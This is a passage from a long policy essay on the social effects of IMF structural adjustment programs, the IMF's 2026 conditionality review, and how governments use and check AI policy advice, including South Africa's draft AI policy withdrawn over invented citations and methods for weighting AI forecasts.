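The same numbers apply when incomes fall. In a country with a Gini coefficient of 45 where 40 percent of people are poor, 3 percent growth in average income reduces poverty to about 36.5 percent without loans but only to 38.9 percent with one loan a year. If average income instead shrinks by 3 percent, poverty rises to 43.5 percent without loans and 41.1 percent with one a year. Poor people in countries with many loans were therefore better protected in recessions but gained less from recoveries.

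Easterly found that the loans had no clear effect on growth and no separate effect on poverty. He estimated that without any adjustment lending there would have been 14 million fewer poor people, or 0.4 percent of the population in his sample. The loans increased the number of poor people in growing economies such as India and reduced it in shrinking ones such as Russia and Ukraine. In the median case they made no difference to the poverty rate.

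The figure of 14 million depends heavily on India and China, which makes it unreliable. Both countries received few adjustment loans, but their populations are so large that a tiny change in their poverty rates outweighs the changes in dozens of smaller countries. The calculation assumes that a loan to India had the same effect as a loan to a small country, though the loan would have been much larger relative to the small country's economy.

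Easterly suggests two explanations for the weaker link between growth and poverty. Lenders may have demanded less austerity during recessions and more during recoveries, so governments kept subsidies while incomes fell and cut them once incomes rose. Or the programs may have barely affected the many poor people who work on small farms or in informal jobs. Closing a state factory or expanding an export industry changes national income but has little effect on a street vendor. Lenders could fix the first problem by protecting the poor for longer, but the second would require different reforms. Easterly contrasts the programs with China's own reforms, which changed incentives for both formal and informal workers.

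Some of the evidence supports the result, which held for expansions and contractions separately and after accounting for how poor a country was at the start. The number of loans mattered but the amount of money did not, which suggests that the programs were responsible rather than the cash.

Selection bias is harder to rule out. Easterly's instruments included a country's continent and whether the country was a friend of influential donors. But growth may help poor people less on some continents for reasons unrelated to lending, such as how many of the poor are subsistence farmers. If so, part of the apparent effect of loans comes from these differences between continents.

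### Inequality, public services and health

*The effects of International Monetary Fund programs* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) is the broadest recent survey of the social effects. It started with 724 publications and kept 53 that examined outcomes such as poverty, inequality, health and employment. Most of these found harm, and a minority found no significant harm or some benefit.

Lang (2016) found that programs widened the gap between rich and poor, mainly because the poorest people lost income. Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2021) found that stricter budget targets increased poverty and concentrated income in the richest tenth of the population. Biglaiser and McGauvran (2022) also found more poverty but blamed structural reforms rather than budget cuts, because those reforms raised unemployment and left governments with less revenue for benefits. A finance minister deciding what to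 resist in a negotiation would want to know which explanation is right.

Bird, Qayum and Rowlands (2021), by contrast, used matching and found no significant increase in poverty or inequality in low-income countries.

Studies of public spending are just as divided. Clements, Gupta and Nozaki (2013) found that programs raised health and education spending in low-income countries, while Kentikelenis and Stubbs (2023) found that each additional structural condition reduced education spending. Both could be right if the loan supports the budget while some conditions restrict it. Total spending can also mislead, because a limit on public-sector pay may prevent a health ministry from hiring nurses even when it has money for buildings and medicine.

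Programs also seem to have changed what work people did. Adam and Moutos (2024) found that the informal economy grew by 1.3 percent of GDP in the five years after governments cut public jobs. Informal workers generally have no contract or social insurance. Kern, Reinsberg and Lee (2024) found that programs widened the gap between women's and men's unemployment.

The largest claims are about health. Stuckler, King and Basu (2008) found that tuberculosis deaths rose by 16.6 percent in post-communist countries under IMF programs. They allowed for permanent differences between countries, but may not have allowed for how badly each economy was collapsing when it turned to the IMF, and that collapse could itself have spread the disease. *Structural adjustment programmes adversely affect vulnerable populations*, a 2017 review of research on child and maternal health, also concluded that the programs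 did harm.

*Structural adjustment programmes and infectious disease mortality* (Nosrati, Dowd and colleagues, 2022) used data from 187 countries between 1990 and 2017. It estimated that IMF programs caused more than 70 additional deaths from respiratory diseases and tuberculosis per 100,000 people, and that privatization conditions caused more than 90. In a country of 20 million people, 70 per 100,000 is 14,000 deaths. If 800 of every 100,000 people normally died each year from all causes, the program would have raised the total by about 9 percent.

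The 2025 review also cites an estimate by Nosrati (2021) that programs caused up to 90 additional deaths of children under five per 1,000 births, or about one in eleven children born. Few countries today lose that many young children to all causes combined, so an effect that large is implausible for a typical program, even if programs did increase child deaths.

Lending can also go directly to health care. Noy (2021) studied World Bank lending in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2000 to 2015 in *For the children?* and found that lending for health projects was associated with lower infant mortality.

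### The dispute over instruments

Fernández Salguero argues that the studies disagree because some use better methods. The studies that found the most harm generally used instrumental variables, and the review rates them as having a low risk of bias. But an instrumental variable gives reliable estimates only if the assumption behind it holds, and the dispute is about whether it does.

Lang's instrument, for example, was the amount of money the IMF had available to lend. The IMF can approve programs more easily when it has more money, and the amount should not otherwise affect inequality in a country such as Bolivia. But in any given year the amount is the same for every country, so researchers usually combine it with how often each country has borrowed before. They then check whether outcomes change more in frequent borrowers than elsewhere when the IMF has plenty of money.

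The weakness is that the IMF's finances follow the world economy. A global slump or a fall in commodity prices may change how much it has to lend and also hurt frequent borrowers more than other countries. The estimated effect of the programs would then include some of that damage.

A small error of this kind can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that in years when the IMF has plenty of money, frequent borrowers are 5 percentage points more likely to be in a program, and their death rate rises by 1 per 100,000 compared with other countries. If programs caused all of that rise, each program caused 20 deaths per 100,000, because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. But if half of the rise came from falling commodity prices, the true figure is 10. Wrongly attributing half a death per 100,000 to programs therefore inflates the estimate by 10 deaths per 100,000. This may help explain why some of the mortality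 estimates are so high.

Matching has its own problems, as the growth studies showed. If it does not fully account for the crisis that preceded a program, it will normally exaggerate the program's harm, because the crisis also makes the country look worse. The review is wrong to suggest that this problem may lead weaker methods to underestimate the harm. Matching could underestimate it if the governments that signed were unusually capable or committed in ways that researchers cannot measure, but nobody knows which bias is larger.

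The review also reports Easterly's finding that poor people gained less from growth under adjustment, but omits his finding that they lost less in recessions.

Kuruc's study of IMF rescues found that output was higher for several years after a crisis when the IMF had lent than when it had not, which is another reason to doubt the highest estimates. A program could still raise output and cause deaths if the cuts fell on clinics, which are a small part of the economy. But a 9 percent increase in all deaths would require severe damage to health care during a somewhat stronger recovery.

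The evidence that some programs increased inequality and harmed health is fairly strong, because studies of different outcomes and regions mostly support this. The evidence on how much harm they did is poor. A health ministry can still list the services that a planned cut would close and find out who uses them, without waiting for better estimates.

### Where a complaint was lost

Suppose a program limits public-sector pay, and a district hospital stops replacing nurses who leave. Patients complain to the hospital, which tells the health ministry. To change the program, the complaint has to reach the finance ministry, then the visiting IMF mission, and finally the IMF's Executive Board.

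Finance ministries and central banks usually handled the negotiations, often without the health ministry. A finance minister who has already promised to limit pay has little reason to reopen the question, because missing a target can delay the next loan installment. If the minister objects anyway, the IMF may take the objection as a lack of ownership of the program.

The IMF mission comes mostly to check whether the government has met its targets, which include the deficit but usually not the number of nurses per patient. The Board then considers a program that the staff and the government have already agreed on. A country's votes depend mainly on how much money it contributes, so borrowers tend to have few. In *Global civil society warns IMF against a return to deeper austerity* (2026), published by Eurodad, a European network that works on debt, Emma Burgisser of Christian Aid complained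 that lenders set the rules and have much more power than borrowing countries.

Complaints can disappear even if nobody deliberately suppresses them. If the hospital receives 1,000 complaints and only half get through each of the four steps, about 62 reach the Board. The Board has no way to know whether there were originally 62 complaints or 1,000.

The delay of a year or two in nutrition figures, which Jolly had complained about, made this worse. In a three-year program with a review every six months, nutrition figures for the first half-year would have arrived after three to five of the six reviews. The lenders would have known almost immediately that the deficit had shrunk, but would have learned that children were eating less only when the program was half over or nearly finished.

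By then, the people who designed the program might have moved to other jobs. An IMF economist whose mistake matched the prevailing view was also unlikely to face consequences for it.

A finance ministry is sometimes right to filter complaints. Opening trade hurts the owners of protected factories, who can afford lobbyists, while a farmer who pays less for tools may never write to anyone. A lender that only counted complaints would give too much weight to the best-organized groups. It would do better to ask a random sample of households the same questions before and during a program, so that people with no organization to speak for them are counted too.

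### What reached the lenders

UNICEF got an objection heard. Its *Adjustment with a Human Face* (1987) found that the way governments had carried out adjustment had harmed the health of children and mothers. Because UNICEF was not a borrower, it could criticize a program without risking a loan. It also accepted that countries had to adjust, so lenders could act on its criticism without abandoning the programs.

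Twelve years later, in September 1999, the IMF officially changed the purpose of its low-interest loans to poor countries. The loans were now supposed to reduce poverty as well as support growth, and borrowers were to write their own poverty-reduction strategies. The World Bank put the slogan "our dream is a world free of poverty" on a wall of its lobby. Easterly, who worked there at the time, joked that staff felt they had to justify everything, even vacuuming the carpet, by its effect on poverty. UNICEF was only one of many critics by then, so it is hard to say how much its report contributed to the change.

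Programs changed less than the slogans did. Many now include a social spending floor, a minimum that the government has to spend on things like basic benefits. But the IMF's evaluators found no significant rise in health and education spending under programs approved between 2008 and 2019. In November 2025, work on social protection prompted by evaluators' recommendations was still overdue (IMF, 2025). Staff had redefined the work by then, and the IMF's Board asked for assurance that it would effectively guide what the IMF does.

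People could also object publicly by protesting or voting against the government. Lenders may discount this opposition if they think people resent foreign interference more than the policy itself. Pinto, Rickard and Vreeland tested that idea in *How the IMF Influences Public Opinion towards Policy Reform* (2025), with 3,649 people in Argentina, Mexico and Spain. They asked everyone about government spending cuts, then asked again a few weeks later with a description of specific cuts. They told a randomly chosen group that the IMF had required the cuts.

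Mentioning the IMF did not make people more hostile. It lowered opposition by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 (strong approval) to 7 (strong disapproval), which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a decrease of 0.24 points to an increase of 0.05, so the experiment rules out all but a tiny increase. The result was similar in all three countries, even though Argentina has had a much more troubled history with the IMF than Spain.

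Opposition did rise by 0.2 points between the two surveys among people who read nothing about the IMF. Pinto and colleagues suggest this was because the second survey described the cuts in detail, including their size and whether they affected education or spared health. Within individual countries, the increase was statistically significant only in Spain.

The cuts in the experiment were hypothetical, and people who actually lose a job or a subsidy may react differently. Still, the experiment suggests that people who oppose a program are mostly reacting to what it does. If so, their opposition is a reason for an adviser to reconsider the policy rather than only explain it better.

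### The IMF's 2026 review

The IMF had a chance to do this in its 2026 review of program design and conditionality, the first since the pandemic. According to the staff's slides for civil society groups, *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025), the review covered 132 programs approved between 2018 and 2024. In the slides, staff asked whether programs improved countries' prospects and suited their circumstances, whether organizations saw the IMF as a "trusted advisor", and how the IMF could explain its programs better.

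For the consultation, the IMF held an online meeting in July 2025, then surveyed governments, its own directors and mission chiefs, businesses and civil society groups. In spring 2026 it opened a questionnaire to anyone outside the media. The IMF (2026) reports that the questionnaire had five questions, took about 20 minutes and received 83 responses, fewer than the number of programs under review. It was available in English, French, Spanish and Arabic, but not in Portuguese, the official language of Mozambique, or in Urdu, which is widely spoken in Pakistan. The IMF probably heard about poor households mainly from organizations that speak for them.

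Critics had doubted the process from the start. The Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF's 2025 Conditionality Review* (2025) reported complaints that it lacked meaningful consultation.

By September 2026 the argument was mostly about "frontloaded fiscal adjustment," making most of the budget cuts or tax increases at the start of a program. Oxfam warned in *IMF-required austerity cuts quadrupled over past decade* (2026) that the IMF might make this a standard requirement. It calculated that the median annual budget tightening in IMF programs had risen from 0.21 percent of GDP in 2012–17 to 0.85 percent in 2018–25. Twenty-five of the 54 countries in the later period had to tighten by more than 2 percent of GDP over the whole program, compared with 12 of 42 in the earlier period. Oxfam also found that more programs set a minimum for social spending, but the median minimum had fallen.

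The starting figure was close to zero, so "quadrupled" makes the increase sound larger than it was. The median rose by 0.64 percent of GDP a year, which is still substantial next to the 0.8 percent that low-income countries spend on social protection. The figures come from targets for the budget balance, which a government can also meet by raising taxes, though Oxfam calls all of this "cuts." Many countries also came out of the pandemic with larger deficits, so the same lending policy could have produced stricter targets.

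On September 14, more than 130 groups published an open letter to the Executive Board. According to Eurodad, they wrote that frontloading would bring back the "infamous and failed logic" of structural adjustment. They wanted the IMF to stop assuming that austerity would solve borrowers' problems and to address how its programs widened inequality. They also complained that the IMF had not published the substance of its proposals. Critics therefore had to argue against a policy they had not seen. The Board concluded the review on the day the letter appeared.

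The IMF announced the outcome on September 24. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that the review found programs had responded quickly to the shocks of 2018–24 and had spared countries even harsher adjustment. Countries that acted early and kept going had rebuilt their reserves and strengthened their economies, while further shocks and unfinished reforms had held others back. Most directors therefore supported earlier adjustment "where necessary and feasible," as long as it was realistic, good for growth and sensitive to the effects on vulnerable households.

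Several Board directors warned against making early adjustment a general recommendation, especially for poor countries and those affected by conflict. Oxfam put the number higher, saying that many Board members had shared the critics' concerns. The objection led to qualifications, but most directors still supported earlier adjustment.

### Early or gradual cuts

The IMF has a good argument that slower deficit cuts require more financing. Suppose a government needs to reduce its deficit by 4 percent of GDP and can do it all in the first year or in equal steps over four years. If the cuts don't affect the economy, the early cut reduces borrowing over the four years by 16 percent of GDP and the gradual one by 10 percent. Someone has to lend the difference of 6 percent of GDP. Critics who want slower cuts therefore need to say whether the extra money would come from larger loans, debt relief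 or higher taxes. Boston University's policy brief favors gradual adjustment and raising more revenue rather than cutting spending.

The main counterargument is that early cuts may come when the economy is weakest. The fiscal multiplier can be unusually high then, as forecasters learned in 2010, so the same cut destroys more jobs. The IMF's finding about countries that acted early may also reflect selection bias, since a government can more easily keep to its plan when its economy is already recovering.

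Early cuts also leave less time to correct a mistake. In the example above, if nutrition figures for the first year arrive a year or two after it ends, the early plan is complete before anyone sees them. Under the gradual plan, the government has by then made half to three-quarters of the cut and could still change the rest. Oxfam similarly warned that frontloading would leave people little chance to assess a program's effects while it was running.

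Oxfam adviser Nabil Abdo said in *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026) that the IMF had dismissed the warnings and chosen a failed form of shock therapy. His criticism is stronger than the announcement supports, because the Board attached conditions to early adjustment and told staff to avoid too many requirements. Abdo welcomed the Board's statement that programs should take account of who bears the costs, but wanted to see that happen in practice.

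Some of the other reforms could help. Staff are to prepare for several possible outcomes, regularly compare results with the original targets and assess every program more systematically when it ends. Those comparisons would expose overly optimistic growth forecasts sooner, but would reveal harm to poor households only if the targets included measures such as child nutrition or the number of people who can reach a clinic. The IMF will introduce the changes in stages, beginning with new guidance and templates for its country teams, and will test some of them first.

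## How AI advice is used in government and who can correct it

Under structural adjustment, many complaints from hospitals and villages never reached the people who had designed the program. Governments now have AI tools that can read complaints in bulk. Some officials have also started using AI to write policy, so it is important to know who would notice if the AI was wrong.

### What governments use AI for

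The best-documented use of AI in government is to read and summarize documents. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes three tools available to UK civil servants. Redbox summarizes policy documents and had more than 1,000 users across two departments. Consult sorts and summarizes responses to public consultations, and the government says it is a thousand times faster than human analysts. Parlex helps officials plan how to get a bill through Parliament. These figures measure use and speed, not whether ministers got better advice.

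*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compared staff at Ireland's central bank who had a generative AI tool with staff who did not. On tasks that involved understanding documents, the AI group's answers were 17 percent better, but the overall results, which also covered data analysis, were mixed.

AI's role in drafting is harder to observe, because readers can rarely tell from a finished document which sentences came from a language model, just as they can't tell from a letter of intent which came from the IMF. The clearest evidence on using AI to generate options comes from researchers' tests rather than from ministries.

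Some governments also simulate a policy's effects before adopting it. *Trial and error reduction* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Hangzhou, China, where an AI system models traffic before the city changes its traffic controls. Average speeds have risen by about 15 percent, but the system also adjusts to live traffic data, so the figure does not show how much the simulation contributed. Traffic is an easy case because planners find out within hours whether they were right, while a finance ministry may wait years.

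Zhou and Liu also cite surveys in which more than 60 percent of OECD governments reported using AI for policy analysis, forecasting or the design of public services. This category is broad and could include a government that used AI only to redesign a website.

Much of the rest is promises. British ministers said in January 2025 that they would "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation, and hoped to save tens of billions of pounds (Bowie, *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, 2026). Padfield, a member of the government's AI unit, wrote in *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* (2025) that officials would be able to detect early problems with a new policy "(almost) at the touch of a button." According to a November 2026 paper for an Irish Cabinet committee, AI should improve services and waiting times (reported in The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink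 how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026).

### South Africa's invented references

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on March 25, 2026. The government published it on April 10 and gave the public two months to comment. The news outlet News24 then found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references were almost certainly invented. TechCentral reports that the editors of three journals confirmed they had never published the articles attributed to them.

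The communications department said at first that the false references did not affect the policy's substance, according to African Insider. But on April 26, 16 days after publication, the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft. Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that drafters had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). That explanation leaves open how much of the rest of the draft came from AI.

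The withdrawal of South Africa's draft AI policy became official on June 12 (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," Malatsi said in September (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026). An official says the public will not see a new draft before March 2027 (Whitehead, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026), so the mistake will have delayed the policy by at least 11 months.

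The fake references would have taken little work to catch. If exactly six of the 67 were fake, an official who looked up ten at random would have had a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and an 89 percent chance with twenty. The drafters, the department's quality checks and the Cabinet all missed the problem. Journalists found it because the government had published both the draft and its sources, but they can't check a memo that only a minister reads.

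Checking references also cannot catch bad reasoning. In *What SA's next AI policy should say*, Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, points out that the draft proposed an insurance fund for harm from AI, modeled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund. The draft did not mention that the Road Accident Fund's model had left the state with 400 billion rand in unfunded liabilities. Fourie wants lighter regulation than the draft proposed, but someone who supports strict regulation could make the same objection. A human may well have come up with the fund, but either way, a reviewer could confirm that every source existed and still miss the flaw. Checking sources would not have caught the IMF's mistake about budget cuts in 2010 either, because the studies behind the usual fiscal multiplier were real.

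### Tests of AI policy work

Researchers have begun to test AI on the work of policy officials. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 110 official reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children in the UK and the United States. The researchers gave language models the evidence behind each recommendation and asked the models to write one of their own. Experts with policy experience then rated a sample of 240 recommendations.

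The experts gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about 2.8 out of 3 for fluency and about the same for relevance to the evidence. But they judged only around 60 percent of its recommendations "actionable," meaning an agency could put them into practice. Edwards and colleagues did not report this rating for the human recommendations, so the 60 percent can't be compared with human performance. People had also already picked the relevant evidence out of long reports, so the test left out a difficult part of the job.

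These ratings don't measure whether the advice made care home residents safer. To find that out, someone would have to follow the homes that adopted it. The IMF's demand that Lesotho appoint an "implementation manager" would probably have scored well for fluency and practicality, though its evaluators expected little from it.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) reports a Romanian test in which six models were given the text of 15 proposed laws and asked to write the official justification for each. Another AI model then scored how close each answer was to the real justification, on a scale from 1 to 5, which is an indirect measure of good advice. The three best models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, averaged about 4.6, and the three from Meta averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

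The models did best on laws that followed a familiar template, such as those implementing European Union rules. They did worst on unusual ones, such as a proposal to set aside money for a particular religious institution, where they invented plausible reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kind of argument but supported it with false details, including nonexistent article numbers. This could easily mislead a busy legislator, because the argument looks competent and only someone who knows the law would spot the mistake.

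The scores may be too high, because the AI judge never gave less than 3 and tended to score longer answers higher. More importantly, a high score means that a model could guess what the government would say. A model that predicts the ministry's own arguments is of little use to a finance minister who wants a second opinion on a budget cut.

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge compared four ways to find the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. The table is based on Leam's account in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (2026). A "code" is a label attached to a meaningful passage.

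| Method | Result | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest reading | All of it |
| Custom version of GPT-4 with written instructions | 713 codes, each with a quotation | Grouped the codes into 12 themes and checked the output throughout |
| Automated script using GPT | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes | Set the rules for merging the themes into nine |
| Statistical model of word patterns | 14 rough topics, with no quotations | Little oversight |

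All four methods found the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security. Only the experts noticed what the documents took for granted. Missing those assumptions is a serious gap in an adviser that is supposed to challenge an official consensus. The test measured coverage and depth, not whether the documents were right.

The automated script still depended on human judgment, because whoever wrote the rules for merging 57 themes into nine decided which themes to keep. Suppose a consultation receives 50,000 responses, 2,000 of them about clinic closures. If the rules combine these with complaints about buses and schools under "public services," the minister won't learn about the clinics, even though the AI read every response.

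### Whether officials correct the advice

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much and discount evidence that contradicts them, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI.

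Both conditions are likely in a finance ministry. Redoing a growth forecast takes much more work than changing a label, and a ministry that chose an AI system because it admired the technology may be the least inclined to check it. But officials may be more careful than paid volunteers because they have to answer for their decisions, and according to the report, accountability affects how strong the bias is.

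Some evidence suggests that the right background helps people judge when to trust AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with similar members of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and had a more accurate sense of when to trust AI. Their training in making decisions may explain this, but people who choose a military academy and are admitted may also have differed from the public before they enrolled.

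The same study found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce the opposite problem, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Suppose an AI system writes 100 memos and ten contain a serious mistake. An official who accepts them all makes ten bad decisions. A more skeptical official who catches six of the mistakes but rejects six of the 90 sound memos also makes ten bad decisions. A government has to count both kinds of error to know whether its officials are good at supervising AI.

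The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments in advance, lists a trial of AI tools for evidence-based policymaking that will study policymakers themselves and is due to start in August 2026. It will measure participants' attitudes, how much they use the platform and, with a single survey question, whether they use evidence in their work. The results may leave much unresolved, because policymakers could score higher on all of these measures and still accept a wrong forecast.

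### Predicting how people will react

AI could help in two ways with the feedback that structural adjustment lacked. One is by reading what people send in. This helps when staff get more responses than they can read, but often the problem is who responds. The IMF's 2026 questionnaire on its loan programs drew so few responses that one economist could have read them in a day or two. Using AI to read them faster would not have brought in responses from any more poor households.

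The other way is to predict, before a policy starts, how people will react. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, tried this with pensions in China, where more than 300 million people have flexible jobs without automatic coverage. These workers can join a cheap pension plan with low benefits, pay more for a better one, or join neither. The researchers trained a language model on survey data about workers' incomes, families and past contributions, and on the pension rules in their home provinces.

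They tested the model on 2,350 workers it had not seen. It scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and was wrong about 218 of the workers. On four other surveys from 2017 and 2018, the score fell to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model without the special training, did about equally well on both tests.

These are good results for predicting which workers are already enrolled. A government considering a reform needs to know who would join or leave if the rules changed, and the study did not test that. The model relied partly on workers' past behavior. In one case it correctly predicted that a worker with a very low income was enrolled, partly because the worker had paid in for 14 years without a break. That guess is sensible while the rules stay the same, but it may fail if the government doubles the minimum contribution.

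The model's remaining errors were also concentrated among workers near the line between joining and not joining. A small change in the rules would affect these workers most, so the model may be least reliable about the people who matter most to the decision.

Its explanations also call for caution. Whenever the AI that wrote the explanations in the training data wrongly predicted a worker's choice, the researchers gave it the right answer and had it write a new explanation. Experts later preferred the finished model's explanations to those of two other models, but that does not show that the explanations gave the workers' real reasons.

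A better test would be to predict who would drop out after a province changed its contribution rules, using data from before the change, and then compare the prediction with the next survey. Li and colleagues leave systematic tests of hypothetical policies to future work.

### What simulated citizens cannot report

Even a model that passed such a test could draw only on what someone had recorded. If no survey records how far people walk to a clinic, a simulated patient cannot complain that the nearest one has closed. The nutrition figures that Jolly complained about in the 1980s came late, and a simulation built on them would have been just as late.

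Old data can also carry old inequalities into a new policy. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, warns that many AI systems embed past assumptions and power relationships. Zhou and Liu describe how England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades after exams were canceled during the pandemic. The algorithm used each school's past results, so it marked down strong students at historically weak schools. Real students could object that their grades were wrong, but a simulated student built from the same historical data would have looked like the weaker students who came before.

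Simulated citizens also cannot vote a government out or take it to court, so officials can ignore them without consequence. Zhou and Liu, who favor simulation, accept that it cannot supply legitimacy or settle conflicts over values. MacQuillan goes further in *Public policymaking*, objecting that AI cannot address the structural problems that prevent change. That is probably true when a finance ministry does not want to hear from the health ministry. The practical danger is that a government will treat a simulation as a consultation and not consult real citizens.

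A prediction can still make real feedback more useful. If a ministry expects 5 percent of workers to leave a pension plan after a reform and 15 percent leave in the first three months, it knows early that something is wrong. This works only if the ministry writes the prediction down beforehand and collects the enrollment figures quickly.

### Groupthink among ministers

Laura Gilbert, who worked in the British government, thinks AI can improve how politicians make policy. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching more than once as "four blokes from the same school" settled a policy overnight in Downing Street, to be announced the next morning. Gilbert argues that in almost every failure, nobody had asked anyone the questions that would have exposed the flaws, least of all the people who would have to carry out the policy.

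Her main example is the Ministry of Justice's £3.7 billion reform of probation (the supervision of offenders in the community), launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly according to whether the offenders committed new crimes. It did not run a pilot. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company, so the ministry could not properly measure what it was paying for. It also had no early signal that it should step in.

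The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22 percent more crimes each on average. For example, if the share had fallen from 50 to 48 in every 100 offenders, and the average reoffender had previously committed four crimes, the total would have risen from 200 crimes to about 234. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

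Before the launch, an official could have asked a language model when the first results would arrive and whether they would show which company was responsible. Either answer would have revealed the problem. Models can also quickly find research that ministers have missed. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents." Gilbert points to 60 years of research on how such labels affect people, which the decision-makers had presumably not read. She concedes that no clear study shows the word "resident" reduces reoffending, but ministers could at least have weighed the evidence.

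This remedy works best when a group has failed to think of an objection. But in the probation case, staff opposed the reform, and in 2016 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that the payment model could not work. The ministry went ahead anyway, much as the IMF did after Rajan's warning about banks. An AI system's objection would be even easier to ignore, since the minister could close the chat or ask the system to defend the policy instead. The objection would be harder to ignore if officials had to publish it with their answer before the policy began, so that probation officers and journalists could judge the answer.

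## How much weight to give AI policy advice

A finance ministry that consults an AI system still has to decide how far the answer should change its plans. Statisticians have had a formula for this since 1969, but it works only for forecasts whose accuracy the ministry can measure. For a decision such as whether to privatize the railways, a more useful question is often whether the government can try the policy on a small scale first.

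### Combining two forecasts

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could be more accurate than either set alone. They weighted each set according to its past errors.

Suppose a ministry gives an AI forecast a weight of w and its own forecast the remaining 1 − w. Let A be the AI's typical error (its standard deviation), H the ministry's typical error, and ρ the correlation between them. If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the variance of the combined error is

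w²A² + (1 − w)²H² + 2w(1 − w)ρAH

and it is smallest when

w = (H² − ρAH) / (A² + H² − 2ρAH)

If the ministry's growth forecasts typically miss by 3 percentage points and the AI's by 2, and their errors are unrelated, the AI's forecast gets a weight of 9/13, or 0.69. The combined variance is 2.77, compared with 4 for the AI alone, so the typical miss falls from 2 points to about 1.7. The ministry's forecast is less accurate, but including it still helps because some of its errors cancel the AI's.

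With a correlation of 0.6, the AI's weight rises to 0.93 and the combined variance is 3.97, barely below the AI's own 4. The AI's weight rises because the ministry's forecast now mostly repeats the AI's mistakes and is less useful as a check, not because the AI has become more accurate. This could easily happen in a ministry whose economists start using the same AI system to prepare their own forecasts.

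If the ministry forecasts growth of 1 percent and the AI forecasts 4 percent, the combined forecast is about 3.1 percent when their errors are uncorrelated and 3.8 percent when the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

### Biases that weighting cannot remove

The formula assumes both forecasts are right on average. No choice of weights can remove a bias they share, such as the IMF's growth optimism. In the example with unrelated errors, a shared bias of 1.3 points would raise the typical miss from 1.7 points to 2.1, which is worse than an unbiased AI would do alone.

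In Spiro's forecasting data, three AI models overestimated the probability of events on technology questions by an average of 25 percentage points. Human forecasters before ChatGPT had also overestimated it by 25 points, so averaging the two forecasts would not have reduced the error. On economic questions, the models were about 8 points too high and the humans had almost no bias, so giving the humans more weight would have helped. The data include only 16 technology questions and 20 economic ones from before ChatGPT, so they illustrate the problem but give only a rough measure of its size.

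*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes using past errors to correct the combined forecast, which takes less data than correcting each forecast separately. The correction works for a constant bias, but not for an error that grows with the size of the policy, like the mistake about budget cuts in 2010.

### When the record is too short

Ministries rarely know the numbers that the formula needs. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, points out that forecasters usually have to estimate how large the errors are and how strongly they are correlated. If the true correlation is 0.6 but the ministry estimates it at 0.8, the formula gives the AI's forecast a weight of 1.24 and the ministry's own a weight of −0.24. The combined variance is then 4.5, so the ministry would have done better to use the AI's forecast alone.

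Researchers have repeatedly found that a simple average beats more sophisticated weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses one explanation, that estimated weights can be further from the ideal ones than equal weights are. But equal weights are not always safe. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, a simple average has a variance of 5.05, again worse than the AI alone. A reasonable compromise is to start near equal weights, never let a weight go below zero, and move toward the calculated weights as the record grows.

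A ministry would need years of forecasts to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate. If one is typically off by 2 percentage points and the other by 3, the worse one would still look better after ten forecasts about one time in nine. Ten annual growth forecasts take a decade, and by then the ministry will have replaced its AI system several times.

Testing the system on past events is quicker, but the model may have read what happened. Spiro judged that the models had probably seen the outcome of 27 percent of the questions. On the remaining questions, their average squared error was between 0.21 and 0.25, and answering "50 percent" every time would score 0.25. This comparison somewhat understates the models' skill, because Spiro removed only questions that all three had answered confidently and correctly. The models are also old. Still, a forecast made before the event is much better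 evidence than one made afterward. A ministry can build a record fairly quickly from monthly forecasts of tax receipts or food prices, though that record would be weak evidence about the AI's advice on privatization.

### The value of a trial

Suppose an AI system recommends a reform that has a 70 percent chance of earning the country $10 billion and a 30 percent chance of costing it $20 billion. Adopting the reform everywhere is worth $1 billion on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20).

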